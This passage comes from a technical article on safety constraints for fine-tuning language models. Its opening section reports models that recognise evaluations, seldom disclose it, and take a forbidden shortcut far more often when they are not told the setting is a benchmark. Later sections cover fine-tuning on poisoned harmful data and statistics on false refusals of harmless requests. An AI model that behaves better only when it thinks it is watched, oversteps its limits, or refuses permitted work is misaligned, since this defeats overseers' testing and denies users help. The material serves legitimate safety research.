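A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS. More recently, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Suspicion alone doesn't make the results wrong, since a model may behave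 the same way whether or not it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment was small and used a single environment, and peralice calls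 the result tentative.

More samples can't correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently in tests than in use. If it fails 7% of the time in tests and 34% of the time in use, a larger test only measures the 7% more precisely. Comparing the model with a reference helps if suspicion of being tested affects both equally. But if fine-tuning makes the new model better at recognising tests, it can appear to dominate the reference without being any safer in use.

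## Weaker constraints that also protect the tail

Second-order dominance compares the average score of the worst answers at every cutoff, from the worst few to all of them. A developer who is mainly concerned about the worst few percent could constrain only one of these averages, or could limit how many answers get worse. Researchers have fine-tuned language models with both kinds of constraint, so there is some evidence on how much protection a simpler constraint gives.

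### One tail average instead of all of them

Constraining the tail average at a single level α means requiring

CVaR_α(X) ≥ c, where c = CVaR_α(Y).

The developer can compute c once from the stored reference scores. For the new model, it helps to recall the variational formula

CVaR_α(X) = the maximum over η of η − (1/α) · E[(η − X)₊],

which reaches its maximum when η is the α quantile of X. The constraint therefore holds if at least one threshold η satisfies E[(η − X)₊] ≤ α · (η − c). Second-order dominance restricts the shortfall at every threshold, while CVaR restricts it at one, which training can choose. The Lagrangian needs a single multiplier λ, and the utility function has a single kink:

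u(s) = −(λ/α) · (η − s)₊.

This simplification weakens the protection in two ways. First, gains within the protected fraction can offset losses there. The reference model in the opening example scored 0, 2, 4 and 6, and model A scored −2, 4, 5 and 8. The worst half of each averages 1, so model A passes at α = 0.5 even though its worst answer is two points lower. Second, answers outside the protected fraction can get worse until they are bad enough to fall into it. At α = 0.25 model A fails, but a model that scores 0 on all four answers passes, even though every answer is as bad as the reference's worst. Lowering α reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

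A second constraint on the mean would rule out the model that always scores 0, and a developer could add constraints at more levels. But no short list of levels chosen in advance guarantees dominance, because the levels that matter generally depend on both distributions, as Lakshmanan and colleagues point out.

### Training on the worst answers

Most published CVaR methods for language models maximise the tail average instead of requiring it to match a reference's. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) do this by generating answers to a batch of prompts at each step and applying an ordinary reinforcement-learning update to only the answers with the lowest returns. A model trained only on failures from the start would have few good answers to learn from, so they begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive examples, use whole batches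 at first, and steadily reduce the share they keep until it reaches α.

They trained GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to continue online comments and other web text without toxicity. The tests used the hardest prompts. On the most negative film reviews, continuations had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. The standard deviations across three seeds were 0.51 and 0.37, so this gap could be partly noise. The toxicity results are firmer, with standard deviations below 0.1. On a scale where higher is less toxic, the method scored 2.06 against 1.69 on one dataset and 2.83 against 2.56 on another. In a single run with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, the method also scored higher on film reviews, at −1.11 compared with −1.51.

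The gain came with a small loss of fluency. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on positive reviews. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

These scores are averages over hard prompts, not over the worst answers. A model's average score on hard prompts could improve while its worst answers became worse. The training method doesn't fully separate hard prompts from bad answers either, because it ranks answers to different prompts in one list, and the answers it keeps probably come mostly from the hard prompts.

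Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead take the worst fraction of answers to each prompt separately and average the results over prompts. This penalises the occasional terrible answer to an ordinary question, although a gain on one prompt can still offset a loss on another. The difficulty is that a batch contains too few answers to each prompt to locate its α quantile. So they train a small network to predict the threshold η from the prompt and α. If G is an answer's reward after the KL penalty, the answer receives

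η − (1/α) · (η − G)₊.

The objective gives all answers above the threshold η the same credit and subtracts 1/α for each point an answer falls below it. During training, each answer above η moves the threshold up with weight 1, and each answer below moves it down with weight 1/α − 1. These updates cancel out when a fraction α of the answers lie below η.

The policy also takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious the model is without retraining it. To make this possible, Liu and colleagues added five small sets of attention parameters, which the model mixes in proportions that depend on α. This increased the parameter count by about 1% and training time by 8%.

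### How much the choice of level matters

Liu and colleagues also measured how well a model trained at one level does at others, which bears on whether one level is enough. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small open model. The table gives results on a task based on Safe RLHF, where the score is minus the harmfulness cost, so higher is safer. The three fixed-level models use Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Standard deviations are about 0.2 for the trained models.

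| Trained on | Average of worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Level chosen at use | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10% did about as well as anything else at all four levels, so on this task a mixture of levels could have added little protection over that single low level. Training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary RLHF, did nearly as well on the broad average but scored about three points lower on the worst fifth.

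A low level reduced performance more on film reviews. The model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.79 at the 80% level and the one trained on the worst 90% scored 0.89, but the difference is uncertain because the standard deviations were about 0.25. The CVaR variant of RAD also received a lower reward than Safe RLHF.

The harm results are limited because the only objective on that task was to reduce harm, so they don't show whether a low α makes answers less helpful. The smallest tail in the table is also the worst fifth of answers, and a model can do well on that fifth and still fail disastrously once in a thousand. The adjustable model does not amount to dominance either, because its behavior changes with α, while dominance requires a single policy to have good enough tail averages at every level at once.

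### Risk at every token

Another approach applies the risk measure at each token as the answer is written. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with nested risk measures. Suppose an answer has two tokens with two equally likely options each, and the four possible answers have costs of 0, 2, 4 and 10. The CVaR of the whole answer at level 0.5 is the average of 4 and 10, or 7. The nested version takes the worse half at the first token and then the worse half of what remains, which gives 10. As answers get longer, the nested measure comes closer to depending only on the worst possible continuation.

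The training loss is less direct. Zhang and colleagues train the model first on helpfulness preferences and then on harmlessness preferences, using a variant of DPO. The loss applies the risk measure to log(π_r(z) / π(z)), where z is a possible next token, π is the model in training and π_r is the model from the previous stage. The tail is therefore made up of changes in token probabilities, and harm affects the loss only through the preference pairs. In the practical version, they set λ deliberately high instead of adapting it, and then average the weights of the helpful model and the safe one.

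They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on R-Judge, a set of 569 multi-turn interactions that tests whether a model detects harmful behaviour without raising false alarms.

| Training | Harmful cases detected | Harmless cases correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 40% |
| Stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, which constrains an average | 83% | 23% |
| Nested CVaR | 81% | 49% |
| Nested entropic risk | 91% | 31% |

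Entropic risk is a smoother alternative that weights outcomes exponentially. Nested CVaR detected about as many harmful cases as the average-based method, with far fewer false alarms. But recognising danger in a conversation is a different skill from avoiding harmful output. Zhang and colleagues tested the safety of generated answers on 83 attack prompts, and their method did better with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Even a perfect record on 83 prompts would be consistent with a failure rate of about 3.5%, so a test this small can't measure rare harms.

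### Limiting how many examples get worse

A first-order floor limits the share of answers at or below every threshold. A chance constraint limits the share beyond just one. Entesari and Fazlyab apply such a limit to changes in the model, using a dataset of prompts with known safe answers. For example i, with prompt xᵢ and safe answer yᵢ, the paired difference is

Δᵢ = log π₀(yᵢ|xᵢ) − log π(yᵢ|xᵢ).

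It is positive when fine-tuning has made the safe answer less likely. The constraint requires that

the share of examples with Δᵢ > τ is at most α.

With the settings τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, at most 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about a tenth of their probability. Here α is a share of examples, unlike the δ in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, which is an error probability for the whole procedure.

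Taken literally, the constraint ignores everything about the unlucky 5%, whose safe answers could become impossible. It also gives the optimiser no gradient, because an example either counts or doesn't. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp,

max(0, 1 + β · (Δᵢ − τ)),

which is never smaller than the count it replaces. If the average ramp is at most α, the true share is too. They set β = 10, and with τ = 0.1 the ramp simplifies to max(0, 10Δᵢ). The constraint used in training is therefore

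average of max(0, Δᵢ) ≤ 0.005.

This is an expected excess over a single threshold of zero, so it is closer in form to second-order dominance than to a chance constraint. An example that gets much worse uses up more of the allowance than one that gets slightly worse, and improvements on other examples can't compensate. It is also much stricter than the original. If every safe answer lost 1% of its probability, the model would fail, even though no example would come near the limit of 0.1.

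Peng and colleagues penalise costs above zero in the same way, and their results suggest that one well-placed threshold can greatly reduce unsafe answers. Near the end of training, only a few answers in each batch were unsafe, compared with about a third under Safe RLHF.

To enforce the constraint, Entesari and Fazlyab correct each training step. Let L be the fine-tuning loss and let g be the average ramp minus α, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction −∇L. The method looks for the closest direction d that satisfies ∇g · d ≤ −κg, where κ is a positive constant. The answer has a closed form:

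d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²).

When the ordinary step already satisfies the condition, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the correction removes just enough of the movement that would raise g. With κ set to the inverse of the learning rate, to a first approximation, one step can use up at most the remaining allowance, and a step from a model that breaks the constraint must repair it. The program recalculates λ from scratch at each step, whereas the multiplier in Safe RLHF has to build up. The guarantee assumes exact values of g and its gradient, but the experiments estimated both from ten safety examples at a time.

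### Results with poisoned training data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method under attack. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers to produce the aligned reference. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half consisting of harmful requests with harmful answers. The ordinary tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A classifier then judged the models' answers to 700 new harmful prompts. The table gives the share of answers judged harmful and the accuracy on 200 test questions, averaged over three seeds for the fine-tuned models.

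| Model and task | Harmful: aligned | Harmful: plain fine-tuning | Harmful: constrained | Accuracy: aligned | Accuracy: plain fine-tuning | Accuracy: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, SST-2 | 0.350 | 0.546 | 0.340 | 0.940 | 0.973 | 0.957 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, GSM8K | 0.350 | 0.637 | 0.360 | 0.170 | 0.633 | 0.267 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, SST-2 | 0.546 | 0.670 | 0.539 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
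| Qwen 3.5 9B, GSM8K | 0.546 | 0.681 | 0.548 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SST-2 | 0.786 | 0.910 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.786 | 0.894 | 0.794 | 0.175 | 0.355 | 0.268 |

The constraint kept the harmful share within about one percentage point of the reference's in every row, and the AG News results were similar. It lowered sentiment accuracy by one to two points. On mathematics, the 4B model improved only about a fifth as much as it did with plain fine-tuning. Two rival defences held harm equally low on that task, but their accuracy of about 0.14 was below even the aligned model's.

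For the 4B model, Entesari and Fazlyab also published quantiles of the harm probability, which allow a rough check of a first-order floor. After training on SST-2, the constrained model's average was lower than the reference's at all eight published quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the maximum. A constraint on one threshold produced something close to first-order dominance, although at three of the eight quantiles the difference was no larger than the standard deviation across seeds. After GSM8K, the distributions crossed. The constrained model's median was lower than the reference's (0.284 against 0.296), but its 90th and 99th percentiles were higher (0.780 against 0.738 and 0.977 against 0.961). The variation at the 90th percentile was about 0.12, so the crossing could be due to chance. A dominance floor would still rule out this pattern, which is barely visible in the harmful share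 alone (0.360 against 0.350).

Safety training had made the reference models worse, raising the harmful share from 0.434 to 0.546 for Qwen 9B and from 0.553 to 0.786 for Llama. The constraint therefore preserved a lower safety standard than that of the original downloaded models.

The constraint did not fully preserve the safety of a better reference model. Another defence, Antibody, produced an aligned 4B model with a harmful share of 0.204. Constrained fine-tuning from that model raised the share to between 0.347 and 0.378, depending on the task, and the shares for the other two models also rose by 12 to 22 points. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the probability of fixed safe answers doesn't capture all of the extra safety, and that the better reference may need a smaller τ. Both explanations point to a weakness of this shortcut, which is that the constraint isn't applied to the model's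 own answers. Entesari and Fazlyab propose scoring those answers in future work.

Each training step took 282 milliseconds, compared with 137 for plain fine-tuning, because the safety examples need their own pass through the network. A version with an adaptive multiplier avoids the separate backward pass. It was about as accurate and equally safe on SST-2, but its harmful share on GSM8K was 0.380 instead of 0.303. Scoring the model's own answers would add the time needed to generate them.

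Raising α from 0.01 to 0.2 on SST-2 had surprisingly little effect on the harmful share, which stayed between 0.300 and 0.320. This makes the method easy to set up, but it also means that adjusting α doesn't control the amount of harm.

### The five constraints compared

The sample sizes below are for a final test and assume different margins of error, so they are only a rough guide. The CVaR sample size reflects that only a fraction α of the answers determine the tail average.

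| Constraint | What it forbids | Per prompt or pooled | Samples needed | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A mean score below a limit | Pooled | A few thousand | The limit |
| CVaR | A lower average among the worst fraction α | Either | About 1/α times as many as for the average | α |
| Chance | More than a share α of examples getting worse by over τ | Per example | About 1,800 to measure a 5% share to within one point | α and τ |
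| Second-order | A larger expected shortfall below any threshold | Pooled, unless the developer sets separate floors | About 7,000 from each model for 20 thresholds when 1% of answers fall short | Score scale, threshold range and tolerance |
| First-order | A larger share of answers at or below any threshold | Pooled by Chittepu and colleagues | About 88,000 from each model for a one-point margin at every threshold | Tolerance |

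The main advantage of full dominance is that nobody has to pick a risk level. That choice can matter a great deal, as the three-point gap in the worst fifth of Pythia's answers showed, and the right level may change during training as old failures disappear and new ones emerge. A dominance constraint uses the reference to set the standard at every level, and the solver shifts weight to the levels where the model has fallen below it.

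Much of that effort may go to parts of the distribution that don't matter for safety. Suppose a score of 3 already means that an answer is safe, and a new model scores 1, 3, 3 and 4 where the reference scores 0, 2, 4 and 6. The new model's two worst answers have improved and the other two are safe, yet it fails second-order dominance because its mean is 2.75, below the reference's 3. The reference's mean is higher only because its best answer scored 6, far above what safety requires. Each extra threshold also adds a chance that a small batch will show a false violation. On present evidence, a low CVaR level or a single well-placed threshold gives much of the protection and is simpler, though the experiments used small models and didn't measure very rare failures.

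A developer can also loosen dominance without reducing it to a constraint at one level. When no available decision can dominate the benchmark, Dentcheva and Yi (2025), in *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport*, penalise the distance from a decision's outcome distribution to the nearest distribution that does. In the second-order case, this distance is the smallest average change in the scores that would meet the floor, and it equals the largest gap in expected shortfall. Model A, for instance, would meet the floor if its worst score rose from −2 to 0, an average change of 0.5, which is also its largest gap. A tolerance of ε therefore means that the model is at most ε points per answer, on average, away from dominance.

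The other adjustment is to check only thresholds up to b. This has the same effect as lowering every score above b to b before comparing the distributions. With b = 3, the model that scored 1, 3, 3 and 4 passes, because its shortfall is no larger than the reference's at any threshold up to 3. The constraint still covers every degree of severity among unsafe answers, but a refusal with a top safety score no longer counts for more than a careful answer that scores at least b. Instead of choosing a risk level, the developer has to choose b, the score that counts as safe enough. A cost model trained with safe and unsafe labels already provides an approximate boundary.

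## What the floor costs in helpfulness

Write J(π) for the training objective, the average helpfulness reward minus the KL penalty. Three values of J limit what a safety floor can cost:

J(reference) ≤ J(best policy that meets the floor) ≤ J(best policy without a floor).

The first inequality holds because the reference always meets its own floor, so the best permitted policy is at least as good. The second holds because a constraint can only remove options. The helpfulness lost to the floor is the difference between the last two values, so it can't exceed the whole gain from fine-tuning.

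The reference has no KL penalty, so J(reference) is its average reward, and the best permitted policy must raise that average by at least its own KL penalty. In the earlier example with four possible answers, J was 0.49 for the reference and 0.83 for the best unconstrained policy. The highest J was 0.77 under the average constraint and 0.67 under the second-order floor, so the floor allowed about half of the possible gain.

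The floor lowers helpfulness unless an unconstrained optimum already dominates the reference. A developer can roughly check this before training, because the closed-form policy shows that the unconstrained optimum reweights the reference's answers to each prompt in proportion to exp(r/β). Applying those weights to stored reference answers gives an estimate of the optimum's expected shortfalls. If none exceeds the corresponding shortfall for the reference, the floor will probably reduce helpfulness only slightly, though the estimate is poor when β is small.

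When the floor binds, only a small share of the helpfulness gain may be guaranteed. Suppose the unconstrained optimum exceeds the reference's expected shortfall by at most G, and the developer tolerates an excess of ε. A policy that follows the unconstrained optimum with probability ε/G, and the reference otherwise, stays within that tolerance and keeps at least a fraction ε/G of the gain. With G = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, that fraction is only 2%. The best permitted policy usually keeps more, because it can retain the helpful answers and drop the unsafe ones.

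If the optimal multipliers have total weight W, loosening the constraint by ε raises the highest achievable helpfulness J by at most W · ε. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound on the multiplier of an average constraint, which therefore also limits how much helpfulness loosening that constraint slightly could recover.

None of this holds if the reference fails the constraint. RAD requires an improvement of 10 over the reference, so the reference itself, with an improvement of zero, fails. RAD could therefore have ended up less helpful than the reference, although all of its variants had high reward win rates against the reference.

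### Helpfulness can still fall on some prompts

The guarantee covers the average reward over all prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, the reference gives a guarded answer with helpfulness 1 and safety 3, but it could give a franker one with helpfulness 5 and safety 2. On the second, it gives a careful answer that scores 2 on both, but it could refuse, with helpfulness 0 and safety 3.

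The franker answer alone would break the floor, because both safety scores would then be 2. Refusing the second prompt brings the scores back to 2 and 3, so the new model meets the first-order and second-order floors, and average helpfulness rises from 1.5 to 2.5. But people who send the second prompt now get a refusal instead of a useful answer.

The closed-form policy limits such losses. For the optimal utility u, the best policy maximises reward plus u, minus the KL penalty, on each prompt separately. The average reward on a prompt can therefore fall only if the average safety utility on that prompt rises by at least as much. This limit does little for users whose requests the model now refuses, because safety can have a very high value under u.

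A separate floor for each prompt would extend the guarantee to each prompt, because the reference would then be permitted on every one. In this example, it would also prevent the entire gain, because it would rule out the franker answer to the first prompt.

### A choice of three responses

An example with one prompt, three possible responses and no KL penalty shows how the constraints differ. A harmful answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a careful answer scores 2 for both, and a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. The reference model gives these responses with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so it averages 1.4 for helpfulness and 2 for safety.

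Under first-order dominance, at most 20% of the responses may score 0 and at most 60% may score 2 or less, so at least 40% must be refusals. The reference is already the most helpful policy within these limits, so helpfulness cannot increase.

Second-order dominance allows the model to answer carefully every time, which raises helpfulness to 2. Its average safety score stays at 2, and its worst score rises from 0 to 2. A constraint on the average safety score leads to the same policy.

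Now suppose the harmful answer scores 9 for helpfulness, perhaps because the reward model values detailed instructions. The table gives the percentages of harmful answers, careful answers and refusals in the best policy, followed by its average helpfulness. In the last row, any safety score above 2 counts as 2.

| Constraint | Harmful answer worth 3 | Harmful answer worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20 / 40 / 40: 1.4 | 20 / 40 / 40: 2.6 |
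| None | 100 / 0 / 0: 3.0 | 100 / 0 / 0: 9.0 |
| Average | 0 / 100 / 0: 2.0 | 33 / 0 / 67: 3.0 |
| First-order | 20 / 40 / 40: 1.4 | 20 / 40 / 40: 2.6 |
| Second-order | 0 / 100 / 0: 2.0 | 20 / 40 / 40: 2.6 |
| Second-order, safety capped at 2 | 20 / 80 / 0: 2.2 | 20 / 80 / 0: 3.4 |

Under the average constraint, harmful answers rise from 20% to 33%, and refusals offset them in the average. The second-order floor forbids this, but the best policy it allows is no more helpful than the reference policy.

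One exchange explains these results. Three careful answers have a total safety score of 6, and so do one harmful answer and two refusals. Second-order dominance allows a model to replace the harmful answer and the refusals with careful answers, but not the reverse. The average constraint allows the exchange in both directions, and first-order dominance allows it in neither. The careful answers have a total helpfulness of 6, so they earn more reward as long as the harmful answer's helpfulness is below 6. In that range, the second-order floor gives up no helpfulness compared with the average constraint. Above 6, it gives up helpfulness that the model could gain only by causing more harm.

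Allowing a small tolerance recovers some of that helpfulness. With the harmful answer worth 9 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the best policy gives harmful answers 20.5% of the time and careful ones 39.5% of the time. This raises helpfulness from 2.6 to 2.635, a gain of 3.5 units per unit of tolerance.

The result also depends on the safety score given to refusals. If a refusal scored 4 instead of 3, the reference's average safety score would be 2.4, so always answering carefully would fail the second-order floor. If the harmful answer's helpfulness is 3, the best policy would then refuse 20% of the time and have a helpfulness of 1.6, which is 0.4 lower than when a refusal scores 3.

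Capping the safety score removes any reason to refuse, and even at 9 it produces more helpfulness than the average constraint with fewer harmful answers. But it also removes the incentive to eliminate harmful answers, which the uncapped floor provided when they were worth 3. Once a refusal scores no higher than a careful answer, the model gains nothing by producing fewer harmful answers than the floor allows.

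### False refusals after safety training

The evidence on how much a second-order floor would reduce helpfulness is indirect. Most studies measure how much helpfulness a model loses when training makes it much safer, whereas a floor only requires that the model not become less safe.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety-training methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The second column below gives the average share of harmless requests each model refused on three benchmarks, and the third gives the average share of safe responses on two benchmarks of harmful requests.

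| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |

SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o rewarding the model for assessing the request's safety in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content, answering consistently with that reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. Adding harmless prompts, with a reward for answering them, more than halved false refusals and lowered safety by three points. The harmless prompts came from FalseReject, which also supplied one of the three tests, but false refusals fell on the other two as well.

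A floor set by the untrained model would require only about 52% safe responses. The SafeChain model exceeds that and refuses fewer harmless requests than before, so a model can meet this floor without refusing more harmless requests. The models that refused 22% to 65% of harmless requests all gave at least 94% safe responses, far above the floor. The comparison uses only safe and unsafe labels, so it can't show whether the SafeChain model's worst answers were as harmful as the untrained model's.

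Some false refusals seem to come from the wording of the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into the statement that the model won't help and the explanation of why. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals with little loss of safety. A dominance floor doesn't prescribe any wording, so developers could combine it with this kind of training.

OpenAI has tested a more direct way to replace refusals with careful answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave each response a reward of h · s, where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. An explanation of why the model can't help, or a safer alternative, also counts towards h. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with this reward and one to refuse unsafe requests.

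Human reviewers compared the two on 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the first model's responses safe and 87% of the second's, and found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%. The first model also gave a third fewer responses with the lowest safety rating. Many policies may therefore be more helpful than a refusal-trained model and about as safe. Such policies must exist if a safety floor is to reduce helpfulness only slightly.

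On openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, an automatic grader found slightly more unsafe answers from the model trained on h · s than from the refusal-trained model. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. A first-order dominance constraint would rule out any increase in the share of unsafe answers, however mild they were, while a second-order constraint would allow the increase if severity fell enough.

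### Capability lost to safety training

Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics or science, a loss that researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) follows a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through its training. The researchers started with the instruction-following version, took a version that others had trained to reason step by step, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 safety examples. The examples came from either DirectRefusal, which pairs a short, fixed line of reasoning with a refusal, or SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. Accuracy is the average over three benchmarks of mathematics and science.

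| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Which models a floor would permit here depends on the reference. If the reference is the reasoning model, both safety-trained models meet the limit on harmful answers because they give fewer than it does. If the reference is the original model, the SafeChain model fails because it gives harmful answers almost twice as often as the original. The DirectRefusal model passes on this measure but is less accurate than the original.

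Reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% and accuracy by 22.6 points. A developer who wanted to keep the original model's safety would have applied the floor during this training, but the study doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain would have remained. In the closest measurement, a 4-billion-parameter model trained under Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint against losing safe answers kept only about a fifth of its gain on school mathematics.

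Much of the safety tax seems to come from the training text, not from safe behaviour itself. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the safety dataset DirectRefusal. The model's safety rate rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They then had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained a fresh copy on the result. This copy had a safety rate of 96.3% and an average accuracy of 48.7%.

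The same method recovered 21 points of accuracy on a second dataset but only 3 on a third. Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more when training moved the model further from its original distribution. The *Safety Tax* results fit this explanation. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and training on them lowered a related DeepSeek model's accuracy on a science benchmark by only one point, compared with seven for the Qwen reasoning model. However, the training also reduced harmful answers much less in the DeepSeek model.

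These losses come from imitating fixed examples. A dominance floor should cause smaller losses because it scores the model's own answers and the KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference, but no experiment has tested this.

An older experiment with average costs gives a rough estimate of how much helpfulness is lost under a relative constraint. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) reports an average reward of 1.78 and an average cost of 10.63 for a supervised model. Ordinary preference training raised the reward to 6.16 and the cost to 12.45. The paper's constrained method, which aimed for an average cost of at most 0, reached a reward of 4.26 and a cost of −0.58.

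A floor on the average would have required an average cost of 10.63 or less, which the constrained model would have met easily. Setting aside noise and the KL penalty, that floor could have removed at most 1.9 of the 4.4 points of reward that unconstrained training gained. A dominance floor might have removed more, but the published means and standard deviations don't show whether the constrained model would have met one.

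Huang and colleagues, who designed the two-stage method for fitting multipliers before training, also measured this trade-off. They required the new model's average safety to exceed the reference's by margins from −1.4 to 5.4. A margin of zero sets the floor at the reference's average. Models trained with larger multipliers were safer but less helpful, so the loss in helpfulness likely depends heavily on how much improvement the developer demands beyond the floor.

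### Adding a floor on helpfulness

A second floor, on helpfulness, would rule out some of these losses. The reference policy meets both floors, so the best permitted policy is still at least as good as the reference on the training objective. Dai and colleagues, who built light-SD, note that their method extends to several dominance constraints, each with its own benchmark.

Adding a helpfulness floor to the safety floor leaves less room for improvement, and sometimes none. In the two-prompt example, refusing the second request lowers the worst helpfulness score from 1 to 0, so a second-order helpfulness floor rules it out. Without that refusal, the safety floor rules out the franker answer to the first prompt. Only the reference satisfies both floors, so the gain of 1.0 is lost.

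In the three-response example with the harmful answer worth 3, always answering carefully meets both second-order floors, so adding the second floor does not reduce helpfulness. Combining two first-order floors again leaves only the reference. The harmful answer is the most helpful, so the helpfulness floor requires the model to give it at least 20% of the time, while the safety floor allows it at most 20% of the time and requires at least 40% refusals.

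A developer can avoid much of this conflict by imposing the safety floor on harmful requests and the helpfulness floor on harmless ones, where a good answer is both safe and useful. This would have caught the false refusals in the SAVeR² study, where even the version trained on harmless prompts refused 22.3% of the harmless test requests, compared with 4.7% for the original model.

For general abilities such as mathematics, training can enforce an approximate floor on average performance. In SAVeR², Sun and colleagues compute one gradient for safety and another for reasoning. If the safety step would reduce the reasoning reward, they remove the part that points against the reasoning gradient. This correction works much like Entesari and Fazlyab's, but it protects reasoning instead of safety. The guarantee holds only for very small steps, and the loss of reasoning reward that can build up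 depends on the squares of the step sizes.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, SAVeR² raised average safety from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average general performance fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 93.1% with the correction and 90.6% without it. Training included mathematics and coding problems, which probably helped preserve these abilities. A floor on average performance wouldn't prevent the model from getting much worse at one subject while improving at another.

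### Scoring safety and helpfulness together

Separate floors can miss a rise in answers that are both unsafe and unhelpful, as an earlier example showed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends measuring safety and utility jointly. Two separate averages aren't enough to detect this problem.

OpenAI's product h · s measures helpfulness and safety jointly, but it would make a poor floor by itself. A dangerous answer with s = 0 and a useless refusal with h = 0 both score zero, so a model could replace every useless refusal with a dangerous answer and still pass. The product works better as an objective alongside a separate safety floor.

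*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives safety strict priority. A model scores several of its own responses to a prompt, and is then trained to prefer the safer of two responses, or the more helpful one if they are equally safe. This rule, applied literally to the three responses above, would always favour refusal, because a refusal scores 3 for safety and a careful answer only 2. However, *SPA* keeps a prompt for training only if the model can write a revised response that scores higher than all its first attempts on both safety and helpfulness. This filter favours prompts where the two don't conflict.

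Dominance also has a joint version, which *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) uses to compare language models on several measures at once. One model dominates another in the first order if their responses can be paired so that the first model's response is at least as good on every measure in every pair. This detects the problem with separate floors, because no reference response in that example is bad enough to be paired with one that is both unsafe and unhelpful.

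But joint first-order dominance is extremely strict. In the three-response example, no response is at least as good as another on both measures, so each can be paired only with itself, which makes the reference the only permitted policy.

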